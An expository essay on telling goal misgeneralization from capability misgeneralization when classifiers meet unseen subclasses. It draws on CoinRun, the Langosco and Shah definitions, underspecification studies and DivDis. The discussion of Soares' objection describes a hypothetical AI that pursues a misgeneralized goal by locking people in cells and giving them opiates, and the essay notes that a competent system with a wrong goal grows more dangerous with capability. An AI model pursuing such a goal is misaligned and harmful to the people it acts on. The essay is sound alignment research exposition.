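# Whether failures on unseen subclasses are goal misgeneralization or capability misgeneralization

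## What happens when a model meets a subclass it never saw?

Machine-learning systems usually learn a broad label from examples that cover only some of the things the label applies to. A model learns "dog" from photographs of a few breeds, or "disease" from the patients of one hospital, and then people use it on other breeds and other patients. When it gets a new kind wrong, it may have learned a different concept from the one its designers wanted and applied it competently, which AI safety researchers call *goal misgeneralization*. Or its competence may have broken down, so that it could not make out what the photograph showed, which is called *capability misgeneralization*.

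A model trained to sort photographs into "dog" and "cat" might see only poodles and terriers as examples of dogs, then label a Dalmatian "cat". The breeds in this example come from *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020), a set of tests that hold back some subclasses of each label during training to check whether the model still labels them correctly.

### Training on broad labels

A *class* is a label that a model learns to predict, and its *subclasses* are the finer kinds within it that the label does not mention. In a training set of photographs with one-word labels, for example, "dog" is a class and "poodle" is a subclass. The photographs of poodles are labeled only "dog", so the network is never told that some of the dogs are poodles.

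Designers leave the subclasses out because they are harder to label or, sometimes, because nobody knows in advance what they are. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Addressing Hidden Stratification* that almost anyone can sort cats from dogs quickly, while naming the breed takes specialized knowledge and a longer look. Many medical labels also cover several subclasses. "Lung cancer" includes solid and subsolid tumours, central and peripheral ones. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) noted that the subsets within such a label often differ in how they look and in what they mean for the patient.

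Sohoni and colleagues modeled the situation simply. Each animal has attributes $Z = (Z_1, Z_2)$, say species and breed. The photograph depends on both, but the label $Y$ depends only on $Z_1$. Differences in the photograph due to breed therefore don't affect the label, and the network has to learn from the examples which differences these are.

The network does its work in two stages. Most of its layers turn a photograph $x$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, the *representation*. In a network that sorts dogs from cats well, these numbers vary with things like the shape of the ears or the texture of the fur, though a single number seldom matches a word so neatly. The *last layer* then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for each class:

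$$s_{\text{dog}}(x) = w_{\text{dog}} \cdot \phi(x) + b_{\text{dog}}, \qquad s_{\text{cat}}(x) = w_{\text{cat}} \cdot \phi(x) + b_{\text{cat}}$$

Training starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts the weights in both stages to reduce the average *loss*, a measure of how far the outputs fall from the labels. The model computes two scores for any picture and outputs the class with the higher one. It can't answer "neither" or "I can't tell", so it has to put a Dalmatian in one of the two classes.

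### Absent, rare and common subclasses

Since training lowers an average, it matters how much each subclass contributes. Write $\alpha_g$ for the share of subclass $g$ in the training data and $L_g$ for the model's average loss on it. The quantity that training lowers is

$$L = \sum_g \alpha_g L_g .$$

If 1% of the photographs show Dalmatians, the model can get every Dalmatian wrong with little effect on its overall error. Sohoni and colleagues illustrated this with two classes that each have a common and a rare subclass. A horizontal line would separate the classes well for all four subclasses, but ordinary training finds a diagonal line that suits the two common subclasses and leaves both rare ones on the wrong side.

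The effect also appears in real data. A network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined found 98.1% of the hip fractures in a test set of X-rays, but only 91.1% of those in the neck of the thigh bone (13% of the fractures) and 90.0% of the subtle ones (6%). Rarity doesn't fully explain these gaps, since the network found 95.7% of another type that made up only 5% of the fractures. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term *hidden stratification* for cases where an average score conceals large differences between unlabelled subclasses.

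An *unseen* subclass has $\alpha_g = 0$. A designer who knows about a rare subclass can give its few examples extra weight, but an unseen subclass has no examples to reweight. More importantly for telling the two diagnoses apart, a rare subclass comes with labels. One Dalmatian labeled "dog" is evidence that the designers' concept includes Dalmatians, even if training makes poor use of it. Without any Dalmatians, the training data contain no direct evidence of whether the concept includes them.

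Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, kept the two situations apart in their general account of *subpopulation shift*. They described the training data as a mixture of groups with shares $\alpha_g$, and the data that the model meets in use as a mixture of the same groups with other shares $\beta_g$. The shift is the change from one set of shares to the other, while the class labels stay the same. Unseen subclasses are the case where $\alpha_g$ is zero and $\beta_g$ is not. (The literature has several words for these things; "subtype", "subpopulation" and "attribute" often do the work of "subclass".)

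An unseen subclass differs from a wholly new class because the model can still give the right answer. A model that can output only "dog" or "cat" can label a Dalmatian correctly, but it has no correct label for a wombat. *Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks Helps in Subpopulation Shift* (Mukherjee, Garg and Roy, 2021) gives a second example of an unseen subclass. A model for a self-driving car learns "small vehicle" from golf cars and race cars, and "large vehicle" from fire trucks and double-decker buses. On the road it meets sedans and school buses, but its task is still to tell small vehicles from large ones.

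How badly do models do on unseen subclasses? It depends a great deal on how many subclasses they did see. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained a standard image network from scratch on 25 broad classes, some of which covered many kinds of thing and others very few. Here are three of them:

| Class | Kinds seen in training | Accuracy on new photographs of seen kinds | Accuracy on unseen kinds |
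|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 117 | 98.7% | 96.0% |
| Cat | 5 | 89.7% | 67.0% |
| Big cat | 3 | 96.0% | 5.3% |

So a real network trained on 117 kinds of dog would probably classify the Dalmatian correctly, but the one in the running example was trained on only two.

Classes with more kinds may also have more photographs, so Su and colleagues fixed the number of photographs per class and varied only how many kinds they came from. Accuracy on unseen kinds was 26.1% with one kind per class and 45.8% with four, so variety itself helps. Both diagnoses predict this, because more varied dogs rule out more of the wrong ideas a network could form about what "dog" means and also give it more practice at making out dogs of different shapes.

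### Two explanations for one wrong answer

Suppose the terriers and poodles in the training set all had rough coats and the cats all had smooth ones. The rule "rough coat means dog" would then sort the training photographs perfectly. If a network that had learned this rule were shown a Dalmatian, it would detect the smooth coat and output "cat", applying its rule correctly. The learned concept is partly narrower than the intended one, since it excludes smooth-haired dogs, and partly just different, since it would include a curly-haired cat.

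Suppose instead that the network has learned something close to the right concept, based on muzzles, ears and build, but all its training dogs had plain coats. On a Dalmatian, the black spots break up the outline of the head, and the numbers that tracked the muzzle well on poodles come out more or less at random. The last layer adds up these poor measurements as usual, and "cat" ends up slightly ahead. In this case the network's rule for telling dogs from cats may be fine, but it failed to measure the features that the rule depends on.

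Training shapes the representation and the last layer together, so I don't think we can attribute the wrong concept solely to the last layer and the failed measurement solely to the representation.

A network that can classify its whole training set by coat alone may never learn to represent muzzles. It would then have the wrong concept and also be unable to apply the right one.

Accuracy cannot separate the two explanations, because it depends only on the model's output and the correct label, and under both explanations the output is "cat" and the label is "dog". The error rate over many Dalmatians does not always separate them either. A model that guesses blindly between two classes is right about half the time and one that follows the coat rule is wrong every time, but a measurement failure can also make the model wrong every time if spots distort the numbers in the same direction on every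 Dalmatian. The same problem arises with the big cats in the table. Blind guessing among 25 classes would be right 4% of the time, close to the 5.3% that Su and colleagues measured, but a consistent rule that sent nearly all the new big cats to the neighbouring class "cat" would score about as low.

The two failures are easier to tell apart when a system acts over time. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studied programs that learn to play simple video games from rewards. When such a program dodges every obstacle on its way to the wrong place, it is clearly competent. A classifier outputs only a label, so there is no series of actions to observe, and Langosco and colleagues noted that the two failures are hard to disentangle in that setting. The distinction is still useful for classifiers, and *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) offers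 a definition that covers any kind of learning.

The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Better measurement would fix the spotted-coat failure, but Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argued in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that general improvements may do nothing for a system with the wrong goal, or may do harm. An incompetent system risks only accidents, according to Langosco and colleagues, but a competent one with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

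### A wrong answer presupposes an intended one

In one video-game experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a program to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that held a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The rewards in training fitted "go to the line" and "go to the yellow thing" equally well, and they called the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted the program to go to lines.

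The same condition applies to every classifier. Calling "cat" a wrong answer for the Dalmatian relies on an *intended concept*, the rule that the designers want the model to follow, including on cases they never showed it. Nobody will dispute this answer for Dalmatians, but other cases are less clear. In the tests of Santurkar and colleagues, coyotes count as "wolf", and corn and acorns count as "fruit". A botanist might accept that both are fruits, while a cook might reject both. A model that classifies an acorn as something else is marked wrong, but it is not obvious that it has learned anything wrong.

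Experts' own labels can have this problem. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a collection of limb and joint X-rays labeled "normal" or "abnormal". When a specialist later reviewed the images, the "abnormal" label had captured 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease. Degenerative joint disease was a common subclass, so a lack of examples doesn't explain the gap. The researchers suspect that radiologists tend to pass over findings of little importance. If so, a model that calls a worn joint "normal" may be faithfully following the working radiologists' concept, even though the reviewer would call the joint abnormal.

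Researchers disagree about whether dingoes belong to the same species as domestic dogs. *Conservation concerns associated with low genetic diversity for K’gari–Fraser Island dingoes* treats the dingo as a separate species, *Canis dingo*, while *An isolated population reveals greater genetic structuring of the Australian dingo* places it in *Canis familiaris* with the domestic breeds. More photographs would not settle this. According to *Dingoes, companions in life and death*, the two camps often interpret the same basic data differently, and much of the disagreement depends on whether "domestication" means selective breeding and eventual dependence on people, or just a recurring association between people and tame animals. Until the designers decide whether dingoes count as dogs, a model that doesn't label a dingo "dog" has shown neither goal misgeneralization nor capability misgeneralization.

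## How do the definitions of the two failures apply to a classifier?

The distinction comes from research on *agents*, programs that choose one action after another. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun, a simple video game.

### An agent that runs past the coin

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin, which ends the level. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it had to learn to handle obstacles in general rather than memorize a route.

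In the slides for their conference talk, Langosco and colleagues gave the example of an agent that plays badly when the contrast of its picture is altered, which they counted as a capability failure. In the main experiment they left the contrast alone and moved the coin to a random spot in the level. The agent dodged enemies and cleared obstacles as before, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the right-hand end. The coin had always been at that end in the training levels, so going to the coin and going right had earned the same rewards.

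Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly on some levels. Doing this on just 2% of levels made such levels rare in training rather than unseen, and it greatly reduced the number of runs in which agents missed the coin and finished at the right-hand end. The same experiments appear in an earlier forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, where a commenter, adamShimi, read the chart as showing a fall to about a third.

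The researchers could also count the agent's two kinds of failure separately. Dying or getting stuck was a capability failure, and reaching the far end without the coin was a goal failure. adamShimi noticed that capability failures became more frequent as more of the coins moved, while goal failures became rarer. A classifier's wrong answers aren't already divided into these two kinds.

CoinRun is less clear-cut when it comes to the coin itself. The agent obviously kept its ability to run and jump, but Langosco and colleagues wrote that it "might not" still recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues examined a network trained on ordinary CoinRun levels and identified one internal feature that appeared to detect coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis with coins in random places, they found no feature that detected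 coins regardless of the surroundings, and they called these results somewhat inconclusive. Hilton commented that the coin might have lost its influence because the early part of the network responded to it less, or because the later part gave that response less weight. He thought it was probably a mixture of both.

The standard example of goal misgeneralization has the same two possible explanations as the Dalmatian, a failed measurement or a wrong rule. The 2% result doesn't decide between them, because those agents encountered displaced coins throughout training (on about 2,000 levels, if the researchers used their usual number) and could have learned to recognize such coins as well as to go after them.

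### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues wanted a definition that didn't depend on an observer's impression of competence. They borrowed a method that compares two explanations of a system's behavior, one in which the system is an *agent* that pursues some goal and another in which it is a *device* that follows a fixed table of responses without any goal.

Let $\tau$ be a *trajectory*, the full record of what the system met and did in one run. The goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns points to outcomes, and $d$ is a device. Nobody knows in advance which goal or which device might be at work, so each gets a prior weight $\eta$, and the probability of the trajectory is an average over all the candidates:

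$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the system earns little reward on the intended task in the new setting, but its behavior there looks more like the pursuit of some goal than like a set of goalless responses. Formally, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its trajectories in that setting.

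Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20 by 20 grid, where the candidate goals were the squares that a character could reach. They wrote the test trajectories themselves instead of training a system to produce them. One kind always took the shortest path to the square where the goal used to be, and the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced it. Another kind wandered at random until it crossed a memorized path, and its probability was only 0.07. So the definition works when the list of possible goals is short and the behavior is clear-cut. They acknowledged that outside such a grid, sensible prior weights for goals are generally hard to choose and the sums soon become too large to compute.

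### Quick tuning

*Goal Misgeneralization*, by Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, defines goal misgeneralization without requiring trajectories or rewards, so the definition can apply to classifiers.

A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching the task from scratch. The tuning might be a few extra training examples or, for a language model, a better prompt. A model's behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it does the corresponding task well without any tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the new setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behavior is not consistent with that goal and is consistent with some other goal.

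Langosco and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization does not require the model to be capable of the intended task. Shah and colleagues added this requirement because they would call an inability to pursue the intended goal a capability failure, even if the behavior looks purposeful.

They called the question of what counts as quick tuning "thorny", and illustrated it with a toy program that books flights. The program scores each flight by its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, with one weight for each. Its user, Alice, dislikes high costs, stops and night flights, but her past choices also fit weights that favour expensive night flights, and the program happens to learn those. It is still capable of booking what Alice wants, because changing the three weights is enough, but it isn't capable of choosing the trip with the fewest daytime flights, because none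 of its features records that.

An image network similarly computes numbers, its features, from a photograph and puts weights on them. But someone wrote the flight program's three features by hand and can check what they measure. In an image network, training produces the features as well as the weights, and nobody has a list of what the features measure.

### Applying the definitions to the Dalmatian

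Suppose the network trained on poodles and terriers is given 100 photographs of Dalmatians and outputs "cat" for every one. For a classifier, a trajectory is a photograph and a label, and the reward is 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The first condition of Langosco and colleagues holds, since the reward is 0 for every photograph.

Their second condition compares goals with devices. If each possible way of labeling the 100 photographs gets equal weight as a device, much like the devices on their grid, any particular set of 100 labels has a probability of $2^{-100}$, or about one in $10^{30}$. Suppose the list of goals includes the rule "rough coat means dog, smooth coat means cat", with a weight of only one in a thousand. A network that always followed this rule would call all 100 Dalmatians cats, so the agent mixture gives that result a probability of at least one in a thousand. The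 comparison therefore overwhelmingly favors goal misgeneralization.

But suppose a network has the right rule, and the spots always push its measurements toward "cat". It would produce the same 100 labels. The definition uses only those labels, so a measurement failure would count as one only if the errors were scattered.

Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization requires the network to be capable of labeling Dalmatians correctly. To test this, someone could train it a little further on a few Dalmatians labeled "dog" and see whether it then labels new ones correctly. If it still represents muzzles and ears well, a small change of weights should be enough. If it never learned to represent them, it doesn't meet this requirement, and the failure counts as capability misgeneralization even if the network applied the coat rule perfectly. The network easily meets the other two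 requirements, because it doesn't sort dogs from cats correctly and it sorts rough coats from smooth ones very well.

The two definitions therefore disagree about some networks:

| What the network learned | Langosco and colleagues | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The coat rule, but it also represents muzzles | Goal | Goal |
| The coat rule, and it never learned to represent muzzles | Goal | Capability |
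| The right rule, but spots scramble its measurements at random | Capability | Capability, unless a few labeled Dalmatians fix it |
| The right rule, but spots always push its measurements toward "cat" | Goal, if a matching rule is on the list | Capability, unless a few labeled Dalmatians fix it |

Tuning can succeed even if the network lacked the ability beforehand. A few labeled Dalmatians might teach it that black spots on white mean "dog". It would then label other Dalmatians correctly, but it would also label a spotted cat "dog".

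Shah and colleagues applied their definition to image classifiers in an appendix. One of their examples is a network that was supposed to tell wolves from huskies but detected snow instead, because all the training photographs of wolves had snow in them. They listed the intended goal as detecting wolves, the misgeneralized goal as detecting snow, and the capability as "image feature detection", which they also listed for their other three classifiers. A network that finds snow does detect image features, but the test in their definition is whether it could quickly learn to tell a wolf from a husky on grass, and detecting snow is no evidence that it could.

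### Any set of errors fits some concept

The two failures are hard to separate in supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples. Langosco and colleagues illustrated this with the dispute over whether adversarial examples (images altered slightly so that a network mislabels them) are bugs or features.

They suggested that in a game, capability roughly corresponds to understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward. CoinRun's agent has to learn how far it can jump whether its goal is the coin or the wall. A dog-and-cat classifier has no such separate set of skills. It is trained only to match labels, so it learns to measure muzzles only because that helps it match them. No skill is needed for both the right concept and the coat rule, except perhaps very general ones like finding edges.

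The more serious difficulty is with the requirement that the behavior fit another goal. If any concept is allowed, every wrong answer is consistent with another goal, and the requirement excludes nothing. Suppose the network gets 37 of the 100 Dalmatians wrong, with no pattern to the errors. Its behavior exactly fits the concept "dog, except for the animals in these 37 photographs", although nobody would suggest that it had learned this concept. A network that guessed at random would also fit some concept of this kind.

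The same problem exists in the agents-and-devices comparison. Let $f$ be any assignment of labels to photographs, sensible or not. Someone can always write down a goal that $f$ satisfies perfectly:

$$R_f(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every device therefore has an agent that behaves exactly like it. If both make slips at the same rate, the comparison reduces to

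$$\frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)} = \frac{\sum_f p(\tau \mid f)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(f)}{\sum_f p(\tau \mid f)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(f)}$$

where $\eta_{\text{agt}}(f)$ is the total weight of the goals that lead to the labels $f$. The two sums differ only in their prior weights, so the verdict depends on which concepts the researcher considered plausible before looking. The worked example above favoured goal misgeneralization because "rough coat means dog" was on the list and had a reasonable weight.

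The same trick works for a maze-running program, which fits the goal "make exactly these moves". But a maze has a natural short list of possible goals, its squares and objects, and a single goal such as "reach the top right corner" accounts for long sequences of moves from many starting points. Photographs have no such list, and the nearest equivalent to a goal like that is a simple rule that accounts for the labels of many photographs.

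Shah and colleagues recognized part of the problem and required their examples to involve a "non-trivial task" on which the model scores close to the best possible, though they left "non-trivial" to judgment. They noted in a footnote that the flight program's bookings fit many goals besides the one they named. The goals they had in mind differ only slightly, so it hardly matters which one the program has, but the concepts that fit a classifier's errors may have almost nothing in common.

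A rival concept is evidence only if it is simple, which rules out lists of exceptions, and if someone states it before testing the network. Otherwise, a researcher who starts from 37 misclassified Dalmatians can keep trying descriptions until one fits, and may well find a feature that most of them share by chance, such as a red collar.

Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in CoinRun. Running right and running to the wall had looked the same in every level, so they built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. An agent whose goal was the wall should stop there or come back to it. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, which fits "move right" and counts against "move to the wall".

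### Does the distinction hold up in practice?

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, doubted that researchers could usually tell the two failures apart. She drew on interviews with six AI risk researchers and argued that in real settings a wrong goal often leads to a failure of capability. Her example is a classifier that learned to call skin tumours malignant when the photograph included a ruler. It fails to predict malignancy on more varied photographs, so it looks incompetent at its intended task.

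A classifier can be called competent only relative to a specified task. The one in this example may be excellent at finding rulers but unable to diagnose tumours. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, whether it has the wrong goal depends on whether it could quickly learn to diagnose tumours without rulers, and its failure on the new photographs doesn't show whether it could. Hadshar's objection is therefore a strong argument against inferring the type of failure from wrong answers alone, but a weaker argument against distinguishing the two types at all.

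She also suggested that systems with badly misgeneralized goals are unlikely to reach the public if their capabilities fail too. That seems too optimistic for classifiers. If the test photographs come from the same clinics as the training photographs, the ruler classifier will do well on them, so its developers will have no warning.

She also raised the problem that behavior can show only that a system acts as if it had a certain goal. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of *Goal Misgeneralization* whom she interviewed, said that such a system might just be following the wrong heuristic, and that a proper diagnosis would need better tools for looking inside networks. Shah and colleagues' definition already allows for this, since it doesn't require any internal representation of a goal. A classifier only has to behave as if "rough coat" were its concept. But the definition also requires that the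 ability be present, and labels alone can't establish that, because it depends partly on what is inside the network.

Soares objected to the term itself in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). He described two AI systems that both seem to make people happy during training. One pursues a concept of happiness that matches ours in ordinary cases but later leads it to lock people in cells and give them opiates. The other never pursued happiness. It had a mixture of other goals whose combined effect happened to be helpful behavior until its situation changed. Soares argued that the two systems need quite different solutions. The designers of the first would have to make its concept match theirs in extreme cases, while the designers of the second would have to get it to care about one concept in the first place. He thought "misgeneralization" suited neither case well, and the second even less,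 because the second system never had the concept it would be misapplying.

Several readers disagreed. Steven Byrnes replied that the "mis" refers to the programmer's standard, as when a programmer says that her software did the wrong thing, and implies nothing about what the system was trying to do. Another commenter still found the word misleading because it suggests that one way to generalize is naturally correct, and tentatively proposed "malgeneralization". A co-author of the CoinRun paper argued that if the designers rewarded the first system for making people happy, and the cells count as happiness under that reward, then the reward was badly specified and only the second case is goal misgeneralization. The co-author considered their own definition "flawed in many ways", partly because it is dubious to extend a reward function beyond the situations it was made for, but knew of no alternative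 without similarly large flaws.

Only Byrnes's reading works for classifiers. The Dalmatian label is wrong by the designers' standard, regardless of what the network was computing. One commenter applied this reading to the husky classifier and called its failure "concept misgeneralization", a more natural name when the system only assigns labels.

Soares's distinction still affects what to look for when diagnosing a failure. A network could have learned a single wrong concept, such as the coat rule, or no particular concept of dog, only a hundred weak cues of texture, colour and background that happened to add up to the right answer on poodles and terriers. Even if this is only a difference of degree, as another commenter thought, no simple rival concept will predict the errors of a network that relies on a hundred weak cues, even when the network measures every cue accurately. A comment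 in a discussion called *more examples of goal misgeneralization* described similar trouble with language models. In strange situations they still looked competent in some respects, but it was hard to attribute any simple goal to them.

### What a test has to show

For an unseen subclass, a convincing case of goal misgeneralization needs evidence on three points, beyond the fact that the model gave the wrong answer:

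1. The ability is present. The network can distinguish the features that the intended concept depends on, in photographs of the new subclass, and would need only a little tuning to use them.
2. The error is systematic. The network treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes don't come and go with small, irrelevant changes to the photograph.
3. A stated rival concept predicts the error. Someone has named a simple concept in advance, and it predicts the network's answers on photographs other than the ones that suggested it.

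If the network lacks the ability, the failure is one of capability, even if the network consistently follows a wrong rule. This classification follows the stricter view of Shah and colleagues. It affects the choice of remedy, because changing how a network uses a feature can't help if the network doesn't represent that feature. If the network has the ability but no stated concept predicts its errors, the diagnosis should stay open, because the network may be relying on a mixture of cues, or researchers may not have thought of the right concept yet.

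The rival rule proposed for the Dalmatian is "rough coat means dog". If the network learned this rule, it will also call a smooth-haired Labrador with no spots a cat, and a curly-haired cat a dog. If instead spots are the only thing that disturbs its measurements, it should classify both animals correctly but misclassify a poodle with black spots painted on its coat.

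## How can one show that the training data left the concept open?

The coat rule can explain the Dalmatian's label only because it fits the training photographs as well as the intended concept does. When several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree on new cases, the data *underspecify* the concept. The clearest form is *complete correlation*, in which two cues agree on every training example, as coat and species did with the dogs and cats. One then can't tell from the labels which cue is meant.

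### Four rules that fit the same labels

Suppose a program learns to label objects "yes" or "no", and the only things that vary are whether an object is a line and whether it is yellow. The training data contain yellow lines, labeled "yes", and objects that are neither yellow nor lines, labeled "no". Exactly four rules fit:

| Rule | Yellow line | Neither | Red line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
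| Shape | yes | no | yes | no |
| Colour | yes | no | no | yes |
| Both | yes | no | no | no |
| Either | yes | no | yes | yes |

Red lines are an unseen subclass of "line", and half of the rules label them "yes". If the designers label one red line "yes", they eliminate "colour" and "both". The remaining rules, "shape" and "either", give different labels to yellow gems, so the designers also need to label a yellow gem.

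One label would be enough if someone had already narrowed the candidates to shape and colour. But that narrowing can cause an error if the designers wanted only yellow lines. They would label the red line "no", which would leave colour as the only candidate, and the program would then wrongly accept yellow gems.

Adding cues greatly increases the number of rules that fit the training data. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight kinds of object. If the training data cover two of them, $2^6 = 64$ rules fit, because each of the other six kinds can take either label. In general, a network flexible enough to represent any labeling can label $n$ new cases in $q^n$ ways, where $q$ is the number of classes (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*).

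In practice a network learns only a few of these rules, because its design and training method favor some rules over others that fit the training data equally well. This tendency is called *inductive bias*. When the data leave a concept open, the network's answer on new cases depends on its inductive bias and on chance.

### Yellow lines, yellow gems and green lines

A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues comes close to this example. An agent trained on yellow lines chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time (n = 102). An agent with the "both" rule would have had no target in these mazes, and one with the "either" rule would presumably have gone to the nearer object, so the agent seems to have learned the colour rule.

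Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a problem with the original result, which they called "relatively weak" because of it. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this completely erased the red line in about half and the yellow gem in only about 20%. When the line is invisible, going to the gem is no evidence that the agent prefers yellow things to lines.

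They then built a cleaner version with small mazes, no dead ends and pure colours, in which both objects stayed visible. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their *random seed*, a number that sets the network's starting weights and, here, its training mazes. Each agent then ran the same 1,000 test mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps and an agent moving at random took about 96, so they could measure competence separately from preference.

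Most agents stayed competent and strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, the agents mostly stayed competent, but many now preferred the line while others still preferred the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost their competence.

The picture consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek proposed that green makes a difference because agents relying on the green grid went to the green line, while agents relying on the red grid, where a green line has no brightness, went to the gem. They tested a version of this idea on 100 new agents, trained and tested on plain black backgrounds. Given a red line and a green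 line, roughly half of these agents preferred each, and this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

That is fairly good support, but colour grids can't be the whole explanation. A yellow gem is just as bright in the green grid as a green line, so an agent that relied only on brightness there would have no reason to prefer the line. The agents that preferred the line were probably sensitive to shape as well. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, and the researchers suggested that it had learned the shape and also favoured green. They could not explain why agents trained on a red line on a black background split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem. They had expected these agents to generalize alike, because the red line is visible in only one grid.

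The experiment shows directly that the training left the goal open, because the same procedure produced competent agents with opposite preferences. It also shows how easily a researcher can draw up the wrong list of candidate rules, since most people would not think to include "bright in the green grid". Someone who had tested only the green line would have concluded that many agents had learned "line" and the rest "yellow".

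### Comparing retrained copies

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on new data from the training distribution. Retraining a network with new seeds is a general test for this, which they applied to image recognition, medicine and language in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

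One of their simplest examples is a standard model of an epidemic, with a transmission rate $\beta$ and a number of days $D$ that people stay infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only this difference. A growth rate of 0.2 per day fits both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$. At the peak, about 30% of the population has the disease under the first pair of values, compared with about 1.5% under the second.

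D'Amour and colleagues distinguished underspecification from cases where the wrong rule fits the training data better than the right one. They cited a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried information from the doctors' examinations, so ignoring it would have made the classifier less accurate on the training data. Such data don't leave the concept open, so retrained copies of the classifier should all use the ink.

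One test is to retrain a network many times with different seeds, check that the copies do about equally well on ordinary test data, and compare them on unusual data. Fifty copies of a common image network each classified about 75.9% of ordinary photographs correctly. On ordinary photographs from 113 classes, two copies disagreed 24.5% of the time. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from the same classes in unusual positions and settings, they disagreed 50.9% of the time.

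Much of this disagreement could come from confusion rather than from the copies having learned different concepts. Their accuracy on ObjectNet was only 25.9%, and copies that confuse many classes will also disagree a great deal. The researchers therefore checked whether some copies were consistently more accurate than others, beyond what random errors would produce. Some were (p = 0.002), but the differences had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points.

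A medical example has less of this problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect eye disease in retinal photographs from four types of camera, then tested them on a fifth type. The copies' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The researchers also compared how well two of the copies' confidence matched their accuracy. The two copies were nearly identical in this respect on each familiar camera but clearly different on the new one, which suggests that they processed the unfamiliar images in systematically different ways.

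The average rate of disagreement can't show whether copies of a network learned different rules or are guessing. Suppose ten copies of the dog-and-cat network each label 100 Dalmatians. If they all guess, any two of them disagree on about 50. If five copies follow a rule that makes every Dalmatian a dog and five follow one that makes every Dalmatian a cat, two copies picked at random disagree on about 56 on average. A copy that guesses labels about half the Dalmatians "dog", while a copy that follows either rule labels all or none of them "dog", so one has to look at each copy's answers separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek did with their agents.

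Even all-or-none answers don't prove that the copies learned different rules, because spots may distort the measurements toward "dog" in one copy and toward "cat" in another, depending on the starting weights.

Agreement between copies is also hard to interpret, because they all share the same inductive bias. In the first maze test, most copies chose the yellow gem over the red line, which could have suggested that the training data had not left the choice open. When the researchers replaced the textured backgrounds with black ones and retrained the agents, the preferences were much more divided. The researchers suspected that the textures, which are not equally bright in the three colour grids, had led most of the earlier agents to the same preference.

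### Training rules to disagree

Retrained copies of a network often learn whichever rule is easiest to learn. A more direct test is to search for other rules that fit the training data. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method for this called DivDis, illustrated with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could sort these by animal and another by background, and the label of a single photograph of a cow in the desert would decide between them.

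In DivDis, the network has one representation and several last layers, called *heads*, each of which gives its own answer. All the heads have to fit the training labels. They also receive unlabelled photographs of the new kind, and there training pushes their answers $\hat{y}_1$ and $\hat{y}_2$ toward statistical independence by reducing their *mutual information*:

$$I(\hat{y}_1, \hat{y}_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \log \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

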